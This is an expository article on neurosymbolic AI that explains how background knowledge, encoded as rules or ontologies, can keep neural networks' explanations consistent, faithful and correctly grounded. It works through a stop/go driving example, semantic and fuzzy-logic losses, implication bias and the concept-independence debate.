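# Using background knowledge to make neural networks' explanations consistent with a theory

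## What it means for a network's explanation to agree with a background theory

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which reason over explicit statements such as rules. Researchers build these hybrids partly so that they can learn from less data and partly to keep their outputs within known limits. Another aim is for a network's explanations for its outputs to agree with what people already know about the domain. The background theory, K, is that knowledge in explicit form, which designers give to the system as rules, constraints or facts.

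People wanted such explanations before modern neural networks existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, drew its conclusions about infections from if-then rules collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, reproduces a consultation in which the program prompts the user to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, number 037, in English. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. Typing HOW traces any of the established facts back to another rule or to an earlier answer from the user.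 MYCIN produces these explanations by printing parts of a record it keeps of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, with the reason for each failure.

Even MYCIN could show only which rule it had used, not why the rule was true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only those models could justify the rules.

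A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, with no stored list of rules to print. A photograph enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to produce the next layer's input. The last layer's output might be the probability that a car should stop. Training compares such outputs with the right answers on many examples and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the error. Someone who could see every weight might still not know why the car stopped. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, gives three reasons why a trained network is hard to explain: its behaviour is spread over a great many weights, its layers interact in complicated ways, and it may rely on correlations that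 predict the answer but mean nothing to the people concerned.

A common remedy is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, object that the scores show which parts of the input the network treated as important, but not why. Users have to supply the reason from their own knowledge, which a layperson may lack. Beckh and colleagues therefore propose building this knowledge into the system. There is also a legal motive. When an automated decision has legal effects, European data protection law requires meaningful information about the logic involved, and Stan and colleagues think explicit rules come closer to providing it than attribution scores do.

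### A car that must stop

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) use a driving example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A system receives an image from a dashboard camera and has to choose whether to stop or go. The theory has one rule: the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

The rule mentions pedestrians and red lights, while the camera delivers only pixels. The system therefore has two parts. A neural network, the concept extractor, maps the image to probabilities of concepts, which are named, human-readable properties such as "pedestrian" and "red light". An inference layer then uses K to derive the action from the concepts. In logical notation the rule is

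K = (pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop,

where ∨ means "or" (possibly both) and ⇔ means "exactly when".

The formula contains three names, each of which can be true or false, so there are eight possible assignments. An assignment satisfies K if it makes the formula true, and otherwise violates K. Four of the eight satisfy K: stopping when there is a pedestrian, a red light, or both, and going when there is neither.

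Entailment concerns what follows when only some of the facts are known. Given K, some facts entail a conclusion if the conclusion holds in every assignment that agrees with those facts and satisfies K. "There is a red light" entails "stop", whatever the pedestrians are doing. "There is no red light" entails neither action, because a pedestrian may or may not be there. (Marconato and colleagues also use "entail" for complete assignments, where it means the same as "satisfy".)

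It matters whether the rule runs one way or both ways. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) uses an earlier version of the example, in which a pedestrian or a red light implies stopping, but not the reverse. A car that never moves satisfies that rule. The two-way version also forbids stopping when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light.

Now suppose the extractor gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian probability 0.2, and treats the two as independent. A probabilistic inference layer adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that go with "stop" under K:

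| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action under K |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The probability of "stop" is 0.92. The system can derive an explanation directly from this calculation. Setting the red light's probability to zero would lower the probability of "stop" to 0.2, while setting the pedestrian's to zero would lower it only to 0.9. The system therefore reports "red light, therefore stop".

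Labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in a large set of images is expensive, so designers usually train these systems with only the correct actions as labels. The training data therefore doesn't specify what "red light" is supposed to mean, which causes much of the trouble later.

### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation is consistent if it does not contradict the background theory K. "Red light, therefore go" is inconsistent, which a program can detect by checking the formula. A consistent explanation may still hardly account for the action. For example, "No red light, therefore stop" is consistent because a pedestrian might be present. A stricter requirement is that the stated reasons, together with K, entail the output, as in "Red light, therefore stop."

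Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies that process and will misdescribe it for some inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly because they can't observe the process itself.

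A faithful explanation of how a model reached its answer need not be a good argument for that answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by Camburu, who warns against confusing the two, since the correct argument for an answer exists independently of how any model reached it. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) gives an example from symbolic regression, a technique that fits formulas to data. On one synthetic dataset, some of the formulas were very poor, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the attempts to describe the formulas faithfully in words succeeded.

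Grounding is the link between a concept's name and what the concept responds to in the input. The concept "red light" is correctly grounded if it responds to red lights and nothing else. Grounding is a property of the concept extractor, but every explanation that uses the concept inherits it.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. People act on explanations they believe, which makes plausibility important in practice but also dangerous on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation for it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible explanation that is unfaithful to that reasoning may then be the worst case.

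The table below shows one scene where all four properties hold and four scenes where exactly one fails. The "red light" scene comes from Marconato and colleagues, and the others are made up for illustration.

| What happens | Explanation | Consistent | Faithful | Correctly grounded | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses, the extractor outputs "pedestrian", the car stops | "Pedestrian, therefore stop" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
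| A pedestrian crosses, the extractor outputs "red light", the car stops | "Red light, therefore stop" | yes | yes, for the symbolic step | **no** | yes, to someone who cannot see the street |
| A pedestrian waits on the pavement; a decision layer that learned its own rule lets the car drive on | "Pedestrian, but on the pavement, therefore go" | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| A pedestrian crosses, but the car stops because of brake lights ahead; a separate text generator supplies the reason | "Pedestrian, therefore stop" | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
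| The extractor correctly detects a pedestrian half hidden by a van, and the car stops | "Pedestrian, therefore stop" | yes | yes | yes | **no**, to a passenger who sees nobody |

The usual checks miss the error in the "red light" scene. Under K, either a pedestrian or a red light means stop, so an extractor that outputs "red light" for both gets every action right. Training on actions therefore doesn't correct it, even if the training images cover every combination of pedestrians and lights. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. An auditor who tests the explanation against K will find that "red light, no pedestrian, stop" satisfies the formula, and one who inspects the inference layer will find that it did derive "stop" from "red light". Someone has to compare the concept with the image to discover that there is no red light in the street. The error becomes dangerous when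 engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, since the system would then classify people on the road as red lights and not stop for them.

If faithfulness has to cover the whole path from image to action, this explanation is not faithful, since the pixels that caused the car to stop showed a person. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, limit faithfulness to the symbolic reasoning, which such an explanation reports truthfully without showing how the network arrived at "red light". A claim of faithfulness should therefore specify which steps it covers. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for systems that combine a language model with a formal process. It says audit records should distinguish the log of process steps,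 which is faithful by construction, from the language model's stated rationale, which is reconstructed afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier still, and argue that those who call a method "inherently interpretable" have to verify that claim like any other.

Some of these terms have other meanings in the wider literature. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a much broader review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses "consistency" to mean that identical inputs receive identical explanations, and calls faithfulness "correctness". It puts agreement with background knowledge and plausibility together under "coherence". Grouping them is understandable when the knowledge exists only in the reader's head. Once someone has written it down as K, the two can differ, as they do for the pedestrian on the pavement, where many drivers would accept an explanation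 that the formula rules out.

### Where knowledge can enter

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine knowledge with learning, distinguishes four places where knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of models that training can choose from, the learning algorithm and the finished model's output. Beckh and colleagues add a fifth, the explanation method. Four places matter most for making explanations agree with a theory.

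The training loss can include a penalty for violating the theory K. The total loss is then L + λL_sym, where L measures errors on the task, L_sym measures violations of K, and λ sets how heavily violations are weighted relative to errors. This makes K a soft constraint. The trained network may still violate K in some cases if doing so reduces task errors, and it is not guaranteed to satisfy K on a new image.

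The architecture can contain K directly, as the car's inference layer does. If the layer enforces the rule strictly, K is a hard constraint, and the system cannot output "go" once it has predicted "red light". Marra and colleagues describe a penalty as encouraging compliance and a layer of this kind as enforcing it. Neither option guarantees that the concepts are grounded correctly, because K is a formula about concepts and actions, and an extractor that confuses people with traffic lights can still satisfy it fully.

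Background knowledge can also constrain the attributions. An expert marks which parts of the image should matter, and training penalises the network for relying on other parts, such as the sky above the traffic light. Unlike a rule about concepts, this constraint applies to individual pixels.

Finally, we can use K to compute the explanation without changing the network. Suppose the theory also states that a traffic light never shows red and green together. A program searching for a minimal set of reasons can then leave out "the light is not green" once it has listed "the light is red". It can also ignore combinations of facts that cannot occur.

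Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 peer-reviewed studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and sorted them by when they use symbols. Seventy-nine studies (29%) extract knowledge by deriving rules, trees or similar descriptions from a network after training. Seventy-one (26%) inject knowledge during training. The other 123 (45%) are hybrids, in which symbolic reasoning is part of the model's own computation, as in the car. The yearly total rose from 8 studies in 2017 to 54 in 2024. Extraction has levelled off, with 37 studies in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025, while injection rose from 18 to 42 over the same periods.

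These figures cover a selection of 273 studies, which is only part of the existing work. From 3,749 reports, the reviewers used software to pick 535 representative ones, kept 262 after reading them, and added 11 that experts suggested. They searched only for English-language papers in highly ranked venues, and they acknowledge that the search could miss relevant work that uses different vocabulary, including research on concept-based models. The percentages are still a fair guide to the balance between the three approaches.

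## Writing the background theory down

All of these methods need the theory in a language that a program can process. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in choosing that language. A more expressive language lets people describe a domain in fewer, shorter statements, but a program needs more time or memory to draw conclusions from them. In first-order logic, which allows statements about all or some of the objects in a domain, the program may never reach an answer.

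| Formalism | A statement it can express | A statement it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional rules | This light is not both red and green | Every red lamp is part of some traffic light |
| Class hierarchy with disjointness axioms | Every ambulance is a vehicle, and no vehicle is a pedestrian | Only people can drive vehicles |
| OWL ontology | Every red lamp is part of some traffic light | One object's box lies mostly inside another's |
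| Knowledge graph | Lamp 7 is part of traffic light 3 | No lamp is part of two traffic lights |
| Weighted rules | Pedestrians usually cross at crossings | A rule that no output may break, unless its weight is infinite |

Propositional rules, such as the stop rule for the car, treat each proposition as a single true-or-false variable. They are easy to check, but the list of rules can get long. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) has 243 of them for a set of driving videos, and 45 of these only say that an agent can't be two of ten kinds at once, such as a car and a bus. *On the Potential of Logic and Reasoning in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Herron, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2024) shows that two statements in OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, can replace all 45. The saving is larger for relations. In a photo collection with 100 object classes, listing everything that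 cannot wear things or be worn takes nearly 200 rules. An ontology that groups the classes into wearers and wearable things needs two axioms, one for what can wear things and one for what can be worn.

OWL is based on description logics, which are parts of first-order logic limited to classes and relations between two things. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, give an example ontology and show how it differs from a knowledge graph. The ontology has two disjoint classes, artists and record labels, and allows influence only between artists. The knowledge graph contains facts, such as that Dischord Records is a label. Ruling out "Dischord Records influenced The Smiths" requires both the ontology and the knowledge graph.

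Weighted rules suit regularities that have exceptions. An explanation that breaks a weighted rule is unusual but not necessarily wrong, so consistency is a matter of degree. In the 2026 tutorial *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, Oneto, Navarin and colleagues name Markov logic networks and ProbLog as the standard systems for uncertain knowledge. They also warn that "partially true" statements need careful interpretation when people use the explanations for high-stakes decisions.

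### Open and closed worlds

OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement that neither appears in the ontology nor follows from it is unknown. Databases usually make the closed-world assumption, under which every such statement is false.

Training usually treats a missing label as false, as a database does. An annotator who marks a box in a video frame as "car" and "outgoing lane" leaves the other labels blank, and the loss treats the blanks as zeros. Giunchiglia and colleagues define their labels this way, which is reasonable if the annotators considered every label for every box. It is much less reasonable for the photo collection that Herron and colleagues use, because its annotators recorded only some of the relationships in each picture. Some training photos show a person riding an elephant but lack a label for it, so a network is penalised for correctly detecting the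 riding.

The closed-world reading can even make the labels contradict the theory. Suppose the ontology declares "beside" to be symmetric, and the annotator records only that the dog is beside the sofa. The closed-world reading then makes it false that the sofa is beside the dog, which violates the ontology. Herron and colleagues therefore ran the annotations through a reasoner, a program that derives what an ontology entails. This multiplied the average number of relationships per training image by 2.5. Other true facts may still be missing, and a designer can mark those outputs as unknown and leave them out of the loss.

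Designers sometimes want a closed world. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on computer-generated pizza images. The training labels covered toppings, and the network had to infer properties such as "vegetarian" through the ontology. In an open world, seeing only tomato and cheese does not establish that a pizza is vegetarian, because it might have another, unlisted topping. Mashkova and colleagues closed the definitions so that only the listed toppings counted. Accuracy on the unlabelled properties was 0.92 with the closed definitions, 0.78 without them, and 0.45 for a network trained without the ontology. The measured violation rate was 6% with the closed definitions and zero without them. Violation rates are comparable only between systems checked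 against the same theory, and here the rate fell to zero only because removing the closed definitions removed the clause whose violations were being counted.

### Turning three axioms into constraints

Take three axioms about a street, in the notation of description logic:

- Ambulance ⊑ Vehicle (every ambulance is a vehicle)
- Vehicle ⊓ Pedestrian ⊑ ⊥ (nothing is both a vehicle and a pedestrian)
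- RedLamp ⊑ ∃partOf.TrafficLight (every red lamp is part of some traffic light)

A detector has found two boxes, a and b, in an image. For each box it outputs five probabilities, one per class, and it also outputs the probability that a is part of b and that b is part of a. That makes twelve outputs. Translating the axioms means writing out what each one requires of these particular boxes, on the assumption that no box is part of itself:

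| Axiom | Constraints for box a | Constraints for box b |
|---|---|---|
| Subclass | ¬ambulance(a) ∨ vehicle(a) | ¬ambulance(b) ∨ vehicle(b) |
| Disjointness | ¬vehicle(a) ∨ ¬pedestrian(a) | ¬vehicle(b) ∨ ¬pedestrian(b) |
| Part-of | ¬red lamp(a) ∨ partOf(a,b) | ¬red lamp(b) ∨ partOf(b,a) |
| Part-of | ¬red lamp(a) ∨ traffic light(b) | ¬red lamp(b) ∨ traffic light(a) |

Here ¬ means "not". Each expression such as "vehicle(a)" is now one propositional variable. If the detector gives "ambulance(a)" probability 0.8 and "vehicle(a)" probability 0.3, and the system counts everything above 0.5 as true, the prediction breaks the first constraint. Of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of outputs, 400 satisfy all eight constraints.

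The translation changes the meaning of the part-of axiom. The ontology requires only that the lamp's traffic light exist, even if it is outside the picture or the detector missed it. The constraints require the traffic light to be the other box, so a correctly detected lamp whose traffic light is out of frame satisfies the ontology but violates the constraints. Mashkova and colleagues reduce this problem by first deriving consequences that do not mention the unseen object. For example, if a further axiom said that everything that is part of something is a "component", their compiler could derive that every red lamp is a component and keep that constraint whether or not the traffic light is visible. The compiler never derives a false consequence, but it can miss true ones because it limits its search.

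The constraints are also less general than the axioms, which cover all ambulances and lamps. The constraints cover only two boxes, so a third box needs new ones. The number of part-of outputs grows from 2 for two boxes to 90 for ten. The constraints have no value for "unknown", because every variable is true or false once the system has applied its threshold.

Even more of the theory is lost if the network produces one set of labels for the whole image. Without boxes, "part of" has nothing to connect, so the third axiom becomes "if there is a red lamp, there is a traffic light". The rule that a light cannot be red and green at once becomes false at any junction where one light is red and another is green. ROAD-R avoids this by labelling each box separately. Herron and colleagues propose rules with variables for individual objects, which can distinguish one light from another.

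### Checks before training

A solver can test whether the theory is satisfiable, meaning that at least one combination of outputs obeys all of it. If none does, every prediction will violate the theory. Even a satisfiable theory can contain a label that can never be true. Suppose someone files "mounted police officer" under both "vehicle" and "pedestrian", which are mutually exclusive. Outputs can then obey the theory only if "mounted police officer" is false. The solver should therefore run once per label, with that label set to true.

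The next check is to count the labelled examples that violate each rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues drafted their rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only the ones that every label in the dataset satisfied. They dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect labels violated it. The rule was true, and correcting the labels would have let them keep it. The count alone doesn't show whether the rule or the label is wrong, so someone has to look at the examples.

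A false rule can also pass this check. One of the 243 rules states that a cyclist cannot brake, so a system that enforces it can never report a braking cyclist. No labelled cyclist contradicts the rule, probably because the dataset describes "brake" partly in terms of lit brake lights.

It also helps to check which predictions the theory still allows. Each of the 41 labels in ROAD-R appears in at least two rules, and in about 17 on average. Together the rules admit 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible predictions, or about one in 440,000. The three street axioms admit 400 combinations, about one in ten, and reading a few of them shows why so many remain. One has two red lamps, each of which is also a traffic light and part of the other. Adding an axiom that two objects cannot be parts of each other removes it and leaves 256 combinations, though a box can still be both a pedestrian and a traffic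 light. Lazzari and colleagues compile an ontology into a circuit of sums and products from which they can sample admissible combinations at random. They use the samples as synthetic data, but a designer could also read them to look for missing axioms.

Finally, a solver can check whether the theory determines the label from the concepts by testing, for each combination of concepts, whether the theory permits more than one label. The two-way driving rule never permits more than one, but the one-way rule does when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. In that case, no explanation in terms of those concepts can entail the action.

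The same test in the other direction shows how far the training labels narrow down the concepts. Mashkova and colleagues gave a network pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, with only the information that the second digit follows the first and that 0 follows 4. Five pairs fit that description, and the network identified digits with an accuracy of 0.18, no better than guessing. Adding that the first digit is even would leave three pairs. When they supplied enough facts about which digits were even or prime to leave only one pair, accuracy rose to 0.99, although the network never saw a digit's label. A designer can count the remaining possibilities before training. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) also warns that task labels can leave concepts underconstrained even with an ontology.

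### How often detectors broke the ROAD-R rules

Giunchiglia and colleagues also measured how often networks break the rules when they are trained without them. They trained six video detectors on the labels of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, and checked the labels predicted for each box against the 243 rules. They repeated the check while varying the threshold for counting a label as present from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, each detector broke at least one rule in more than 90% of its predictions, and the rate went as high as 99%. More accurate detectors did not reliably break fewer rules.

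Some of these violations are missing labels rather than contradictions. Two of the rules require a box to contain some agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two rules, and the detectors averaged roughly two violations per prediction, so much of the 99% may come from boxes with too few predicted labels. But at a threshold of 0.5, all six detectors also sometimes reported a traffic light as both red and green. The detectors date from around 2020, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

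### Datasets that come with an ontology

Few datasets allow this kind of measurement with a full ontology. In *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi searched the literature up to February 2026 and found 63 systems tested on 83 datasets, only 26 of which were used to test more than one system. Some of the most popular datasets are collections of facts from general knowledge graphs, built for predicting missing facts. They contain few explicit axioms, so they are of little use for testing whether a system respects disjointness or subclass relations. Forty of the 63 studies report how often the right answer ranks near the top, but only a few measure whether the predictions satisfy the constraints.

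The review left out datasets that consist only of images or text. Herron and colleagues say that few image datasets have a matching ontology, and suspect that this holds back research. They built such a dataset, NeSy4VRD, and had to correct and extend the photo annotations before a sound ontology would fit them.

An ontology that comes with a dataset may not be usable as it stands. The ontology for the pizza images has 66 named classes, and when Mashkova and colleagues tried to compile it into a circuit, the program ran out of memory on a single pizza. They had to cut the ontology down to a fragment with two toppings.

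The alternative is to write a theory for an existing dataset. Oneto and colleagues call curating such knowledge labour-intensive, and warn that rules learned automatically from data may reflect spurious correlations. Giunchiglia and colleagues, however, found the effort of writing 243 rules negligible compared with annotating the videos. The subject may explain the difference, since a medical ontology takes specialists to write, while anyone can write down that a car is not a bus.

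## Adding the theory as a penalty during training

The ROAD-R detectors' outputs violated rules that the detectors had not been trained to follow. One remedy is to add the penalty λL_sym to the training loss, which requires a formula for L_sym, the measure of violations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so L_sym must fall a little whenever the outputs come a little closer to satisfying K. A pass-or-fail check of whether the outputs satisfy K is therefore not enough.

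### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive such a number from probability. Suppose someone drew each concept at random, independently of the others, using the probabilities that the network outputs. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies K:

L_sym = −log Σ_(x satisfies K) [ ∏_(i true in x) p_i × ∏_(i false in x) (1 − p_i) ]

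The sum runs over every assignment x that satisfies K, and the expression in brackets is the probability of drawing that assignment.

In the driving example, the network assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. For a training image labeled "stop", K reduces to "pedestrian or red light", which has probability 0.92, so the loss is −ln 0.92 = 0.083. If the label were "go", the loss would be −ln 0.08 = 2.53.

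Xu and colleagues prove that this loss is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that has a set of reasonable properties. For example, making the theory K stricter never lowers the loss, and outputs that are certain and obey K have a loss of zero. If K consists of the single statement "red light", the loss is also the same as the ordinary one for an example with that label. Logically equivalent ways of writing K always have the same loss.

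The effect of this loss on training depends on the gradient, which is the rate at which a quantity changes with each of the network's outputs. The 0.92 increases at a rate of 0.8 with the red light's probability but only 0.1 with the pedestrian's, so training mainly raises whichever probability is already higher. That is reasonable if the picture contains a red light, but if it contains only a pedestrian, the loss reinforces the mistake.

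The penalty can also apply to unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, with a semantic loss for the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. Accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 78.5% for the same network trained on the labelled images alone. When all the images had labels, the penalty made almost no difference.

Computing the sum directly is impractical for large theories. The 41 labels in ROAD-R, for example, have about 2.2 trillion combinations. Xu and colleagues instead compile the theory into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, arranged so that multiplication can replace "and" and addition can replace "or". One pass through the circuit gives the probability and a second gives the gradient, in time proportional to the circuit's size. However, some theories are very hard to compile exactly.

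### Fuzzy versions of the rules

Fuzzy logic avoids the compilation. It gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with simple arithmetic, so the cost depends on the length of the formula. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes a system of this kind for first-order rules. Neural networks supply the degrees of truth of basic statements such as "this is a red light", and the system calculates a value for each whole formula. (The paper uses "grounding" for this translation into numbers, which does not imply that a concept responds to the right things.)

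*LTNtorch* (2024), a software implementation, offers three versions of the arithmetic. All of them treat "not a" as 1 − a, but they differ on "and" and "or":

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | smaller of the two | ab | a + b − 1, but at least 0 |
| a or b | larger of the two | a + b − ab | a + b, but at most 1 |
| Red light (0.9) or pedestrian (0.2) | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1 |
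| Gradient for red light | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient for pedestrian | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Red light or red light | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

Under Gödel logic, training raises the red light's value but not the pedestrian's. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the rule already counts as fully true, so there is no penalty to reduce. This would also be the case if both values were 0.5. Product logic gives the same result as the semantic loss here, but only because each concept appears once in the formula.

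Product logic can give equivalent formulas different scores when a concept appears twice. In the last row of the table, "red light or red light" scores 0.99, although it means the same as "red light", which scores 0.9. *Scalable Regularization of Scene Graph Generation Models using Symbolic Theories* (Buffelli and Tsamoura, 2022) gives a similar example for DL2, another fuzzy loss. With the values above, DL2 assigns a loss of 0.1 to "red light" and 0.09 to the equivalent formula "red light and pedestrian, or red light". The second loss also changes with the pedestrian's value, even though that value doesn't affect whether the formula is true.

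The way a rule is written can make a fuzzy penalty useless. Xu and colleagues tried to build one for the exactly-one-class rule as a comparison. One way of writing the rule always scored 1, whatever the network's outputs were. Another stayed within 0.01 of 1, and they could not get the network to learn anything from it. Rewriting a rule without changing its meaning may therefore change what a network learns from it.

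Rules about all objects need a further choice, because the system has to combine the scores for many examples into one. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula for "for all":

1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − u_i)^p )^(1/p)

Here u_i is the rule's degree of truth for example i, and p sets how strict the average is. If nine images fully satisfy a rule and a tenth fully violates it, the score is 0.9 for p = 1 and 0.68 for p = 2. The theory can therefore score high even when a few examples violate it outright.

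In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen compared many versions of the arithmetic and found that several well-known ones are unsuitable for training. The combinations that improved accuracy most did not obey the usual laws of logic. No standard choice has emerged since, and users of *sLTN* (2026), an extension of Logic Tensor Networks, still specify an operation for each logical symbol.

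### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so training can raise the implication's score by lowering the premise's value. Suppose the network also outputs a value for "stop", and an unlabelled image gets 0.9 for "red light" and 0.3 for "stop". If a is the value of the premise and c is the value of the conclusion, the score of "red light implies stop" in product logic is 1 − a + ac, which is 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. The gradient of this score is c − 1 = −0.7 for the premise and a = 0.9 for the conclusion. A training step therefore makes the network more likely to predict "stop" but less likely to detect the red light.

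Switching to the semantic loss does not help, because the probability that two independent draws satisfy this implication is also 1 − a + ac.

Images unrelated to the rule add to this problem. If "red light" and "stop" both have the value 0.1, the implication already scores 0.91, yet the gradient for the premise is −0.9, even stronger than before. Lowering "red light" is correct for that image, but the network uses the same weights for every image. Because most images in a typical collection show no red light, their combined effect can lower the value of "red light" even in images that do show one.

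He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, showed this with artificial data in which every blue object is a circle and every circle is blue, with similar pairings for three other colours and shapes. They trained a network on shape labels plus a single rule, either "blue implies circle" or "circle implies blue". The network predicted the colours correctly at first. After training with either rule, it no longer predicted blue for anything. With one of the rules, it also got shapes wrong, even though it had labels for them.

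He and colleagues reduce the effect by giving less weight to examples with a small loss, for instance by squaring each loss. With a logarithmic loss, the irrelevant image above has a loss of 0.09 and the image that violates the rule has a loss of 0.99. Squaring multiplies the first image's gradient by about 0.2 and the second image's by about 2. In their experiments, this helped most when the theory was incomplete or labels were scarce.

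Action labels and two-way rules also help. If an image is labeled "stop", a network that predicts neither a red light nor a pedestrian violates the two-way driving rule, which requires a reason for stopping. A network trained with the one-way rule, which has no such requirement, can obey the rule perfectly and pass a consistency check without ever detecting a red light. Its explanations for stopping would then never include "red light".

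### Independent outputs and doubt

The semantic loss treats the concepts as independent given the image. Most neurosymbolic systems make this assumption so that the network needs only one output per concept, instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n concepts. The assumption also prevents the network from representing some kinds of uncertainty.

A traffic light must show exactly one of red and green, but an image of it may have so much glare that nobody can tell which. The network should then give each colour a probability of 0.5. With independent draws, the probability of exactly one colour is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the network raises red to 0.99 and lowers green to 0.01, the loss falls to 0.02, and an explanation for the car's action would report a red light with near certainty, although the image is no clearer. The loss reaches zero only when one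 colour has probability 1 and the other has probability 0.

A network that assigned probabilities to whole combinations could give 0.5 to "red and not green" and 0.5 to "green and not red". This satisfies the rule completely and keeps the uncertainty about which colour is correct.

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Independent outputs minimise the semantic loss only when some of them are exactly 0 or 1 and those outputs alone guarantee that the theory holds. The paper's own traffic-light example uses the weaker rule that red and green cannot both be on. To minimise the loss, the network must be certain that one particular light is off.

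They also show that the best solutions are often disconnected, which makes training difficult. In the exactly-one example, the two solutions are "certainly red" and "certainly green". To move gradually from one to the other, the network has to pass through a point where both colours are equally probable, and the loss there is at least 0.69. A network that has settled on the wrong colour is therefore unlikely to correct itself.

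Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disagree, arguing that the bias comes from training only on examples that satisfy the rule. In their test, pairs of handwritten digits stood for the two lights, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and each label showed only whether at most one light was on. When the training data included both pairs that satisfied the rule and pairs that broke it, two independent networks learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. Without the pairs that broke the rule, the networks predicted that both lights were off for every image.

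Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that this test is unusually easy. A pair that breaks the rule must consist of two 1s, so it shows the network what a 1 looks like. They changed the label to whether exactly one light was on, and kept examples with both labels. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 can then still predict every label correctly. In all 20 training runs the network learned to predict the labels, but in 11 it learned the digits the wrong way round, with high confidence.

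They then compared other networks and losses on both tests. In the table below, every model predicts at least 99.7% of the labels correctly. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy, in percentage points. The "uniform" loss rewards a network for spreading probability evenly over all the combinations that fit the label.

| Network and loss | At most one on: concept accuracy | Calibration error | Exactly one on: concept accuracy | Calibration error |
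|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| One output per combination, uniform loss | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| Second light predicted from the first, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| Second light predicted from the first, uniform loss | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

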